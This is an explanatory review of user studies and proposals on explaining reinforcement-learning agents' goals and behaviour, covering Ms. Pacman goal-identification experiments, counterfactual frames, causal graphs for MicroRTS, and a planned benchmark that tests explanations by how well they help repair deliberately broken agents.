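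Towers and colleagues think people interpret a saliency map by asking which parts of the screen would matter to them if they had each goal. If the network relies on different parts, even an accurate map will lead viewers to the same wrong answer. One participant found the goal harder to discern "without movement or the wider context", and another complained that the maps don't show the order of movements.

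### Confidence and accuracy

After every answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two ratings.

| Explanation | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among these | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 271 | 57% | 53.0% |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 188 | 24% | 22.5% |
| Reward summary | 180 | 37% | 34.9% |

With SARFA maps, people were confident in nearly half their answers, but those answers were no better than guesses. When the explanation was the agent's next action, people were very confident in 48 answers, and only 21 per cent of those were right. Across participants, average confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.159, so one accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

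Towers and colleagues conclude that user ratings cannot determine whether an explanation works. Their results for the clips are a partial exception. Accuracy rose from 31 per cent when people were unconfident to 49 per cent when neutral, 56 per cent when confident and 60 per cent when very confident. The five answers with the lowest confidence rating don't fit this pattern, as four of them were right. Confidence seems informative when the explanation gives people something they can judge, such as how a character moves around a maze.

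Ratings of the explanations as a whole were more misleading. For helping them understand the goal, participants rated the next action 3.50 out of 5 on average and the clips 3.56, although accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the two. They rated the reward summaries lowest, at 3.01, even though these led to the second-best accuracy.

### A test that favours clips

A clip shows the agent's behaviour directly, while with the other three explanations people must infer it from a graph, a sentence or a coloured picture. People seem to infer goals from behaviour naturally. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) sorted the explanations people gave while learning a robot's policy. Most participants in the groups analysed reasoned mainly about the rewards and penalties of features of the environment, instead of copying what they had seen the robot do.

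The comparison therefore supports showing people how an agent behaves, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of searching for a similar moment. Five seconds of ordinary play from the present screen, or a random clip of the same agent, might have worked as well or better. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a test with a random control. Participants read four of a language model's responses, selected either by an algorithm or at random, and then pick the model's objective from four descriptions. A Ms. Pacman study with the same design could show how much the choice of clip matters.

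Another weakness is that answers are scored by treating each agent's reward function as its goal, which would have been a mistake in CoinRun. Towers and colleagues also saw their agents make moves that did not serve their goals well. If an agent trained to survive played badly, a viewer might reasonably conclude that its goal was to die. Towers and colleagues suggest training stronger agents.

Some participants may not have been trying hard. The survey tested whether they understood each explanation before they used it, but it had no attention checks afterwards. The average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15 by the end. Almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the questions scored above 35 per cent, although the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.325. Accuracy did not improve with practice, probably because participants never learned whether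 their answers were right.

Each person answered four questions per explanation, so one careless answer changes their score by 25 points. This makes the study much better for comparing explanations than for identifying who can use them. It also covers only one game. Towers points out that people treat games as playful and may examine an explanation more closely when a mistake could hurt somebody.

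### Altering the frame until the agent changes its mind

An earlier Pacman experiment helped people by showing them what change to the screen would make the agent act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that takes a detour to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have found the shortest path. If it takes the direct route once the ghost is removed, the ghost was the reason for the detour.

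The method begins by collecting frames from the agent's play and sorting them by the action the agent chose. It then trains a generator $G$, a network that takes a frame $s$ and a different action $a'$ and draws a new frame, $G(s,a')$. A second network scores how realistic the new frame looks and predicts which action belongs to it. Training pushes the generator towards frames that look real and that the second network assigns to $a'$. A third term keeps the changes reversible:

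$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\,s - G\bigl(G(s,a'),\,a\bigr)\bigr\|_1$$

Here $a$ is the original action. The generator changes the frame to suit $a'$, then changes it back to suit $a$, and the formula adds up the pixel differences between the restored frame and the original. If the generator rearranged the whole maze, the original would be hard to restore, so this term favours small changes.

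This training does not involve the agent, so the second network may assign a frame to "right" when the agent would still go left. When Huber and colleagues gave the altered frames to three Pacman agents, the frames produced the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time. That is much better than the 20 to 28 per cent for an earlier method, but a caption such as "the agent would now go right" is still often false. The test was also imperfect, because these agents normally receive four successive frames and the researchers gave them four copies of the altered frame, which removes all information about movement.

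Participants in the user study saw five important moments from each agent's play. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, in which blue ghosts bring the most points. Another had received rewards only for power pills, and the third for staying alive. For each moment, a slider turned the original frame into the altered one. Participants then chose up to two of six listed objects as the most important to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object, either alone or with Pacman.

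| Explanation | Average score, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Original frames only | 0.80 |
| Frames altered by the earlier method | 1.18 |
| Frames altered by GANterfactual-RL | 1.65 |

The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The scores can't be compared directly with those for naming goals, because there are 21 ways to choose one or two objects from six, and random choices would earn only 0.29 points. The task also doesn't test whether people can tell if the agent seeks or avoids the object. "Ghosts" was the right answer for the agent that stayed alive, but it would also be right for one trying to get caught, so this test could not distinguish between two of Towers's four goals.

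The researchers' exclusion rules may have helped their method a little. They recruited 30 people per group and dropped those who never looked at the altered frames, gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast. This left 23 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and all 30 in the group without altered frames, who could not fail the first check. The people left in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more diligent on average.

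Better knowledge of the agents did not help people choose between them. The three groups did about equally well when asked which agent should play for them to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well requires knowing the game as well as the agent. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, although people often assume that surviving longer brings more points. The altered frames did not make people more satisfied either. Users of the earlier method were less satisfied than people who saw no altered frames, even though they scored higher, and some participants in both groups that saw altered frames complained about visual flaws.

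### Would an expert do better?

In Towers's study, the 39 participants who said they had studied or implemented AI were right 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.2 per cent for the other 61. Experience with Ms. Pacman made no difference either. But taking a course in AI gives people much less experience than debugging reinforcement-learning agents professionally.

An expert should be able to get much more from the reward forecasts. The agent that eats dots normally earns a point every two or three steps, so a 40-step forecast should contain roughly 13 to 20 rewards. The agent that goes after power pills and ghosts earns a point only every 20 to 30 steps, so its forecast should contain one or two. The forecast should show a gain of half a point at every step for the surviving agent, and a loss of half a point at every step it stays alive for the agent trying to lose a life. Real forecasts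 are noisy, and uncertain timing spreads a reward over several steps. Someone who knew the four reward functions could still probably tell these patterns apart most of the time, though nobody has tested this.

A small experiment with expert players found a large difference between two explanations. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) recruited eight people with at least seven years' experience of real-time strategy games, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. The agents in the study played MicroRTS, a simplified game of this kind. The paper's method counts each side's units and buildings in recorded play, estimates how changing one count would affect another, and draws the results as a graph with arrows. In one position, arrows run from the blue side's barracks to its ranged units, and from those to a fall in the red side's heavy units. This suggests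 a strategy of building a barracks to produce ranged units that can destroy the heavy ones. A few moves later, a ranged unit did destroy a heavy one.

The experts had to predict what would happen a few steps later. They got eight out of eight questions right with the graphs and four out of eight with a list of how much each feature contributed to the decision, although with the list they could also look back at earlier positions. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance (a standard exact test gives p = 0.077), and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The questions also didn't cover the agent's final goal, which in this game is simply to win.

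Even these players needed some help. One thought two arrows contradicted each other because they showed heavy and ranged units reducing each other's numbers, until the experimenter explained that the units compete for the same production. The players were experts in the game but not in repairing agents. The graphs also describe patterns in recorded play rather than the network's computation, so a developer could not use them to detect a wrong internal prediction that had not yet affected the agent's play.

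### Recurring behaviour and repair

A developer often wants to know why an agent keeps doing something, and examining a single decision may not explain it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. Each play may be reasonable on its own, but the song comes up too often.

They propose defining a behaviour as a function that assigns a number to a policy, written $m(\pi)$, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In Ms. Pacman, $m$ could be the average probability of moving towards a blue ghost across a fixed set of screens with one nearby. If the probabilities on four screens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, $m(\pi)$ is 0.8. To investigate why this number is high, a developer can calculate how small changes to the network's parameters would affect it, or trace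 it to particular training experiences.

A measure like this covers many situations, so readers should be less likely to mistake one unusual move for a goal. But it still describes only what the agent tends to do. A score of 0.8 for approaching blue ghosts could come from an agent that is hunting them or from one that has learned to go wherever ghosts happen to gather. Rachum and colleagues pool three earlier surveys and count 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on explaining single actions, and only three on explaining what an agent is trying to achieve. They describe how existing methods could explain a behaviour measure, but they don't build such a method or test one on people.

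A second proposal, from largely the same group, would test whether explanations help repair a faulty agent. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to break agents deliberately and give each one, along with one explanation method, to a language model that writes and runs code. The model can use the method repeatedly, form a guess about the fault and test it. Participants in the goal study, by contrast, saw one explanation per question and could not investigate further. The score is how well the repaired agent performs.

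Several of the planned faults would be hard to distinguish just by naming the agent's goal. In one small grid environment, an agent can collect large treasures worth 10 points or small ones worth 1. If a programmer sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99, a large treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02, while a small one one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent will take the small treasure. It will do the same if training clips every reward to 1, or if someone cuts the large reward to 1.5 and the small treasure is much closer. A viewer could correctly say that all three agents go for small treasures, but each agent needs a different repair. A forecast split by time might expose the wrong discount factor, and one split by source might expose the altered reward.

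Rachum and colleagues also plan to test the model without an explanation, giving it only the code, the agent's parameters and the environment. They have reason to expect this condition to be hard to beat, because in work they cite on auditing language models, tools that did well in separate evaluations often failed to help an automated investigator. They have not yet run the benchmark, and a method that helps a language model find a bug may not help a person.
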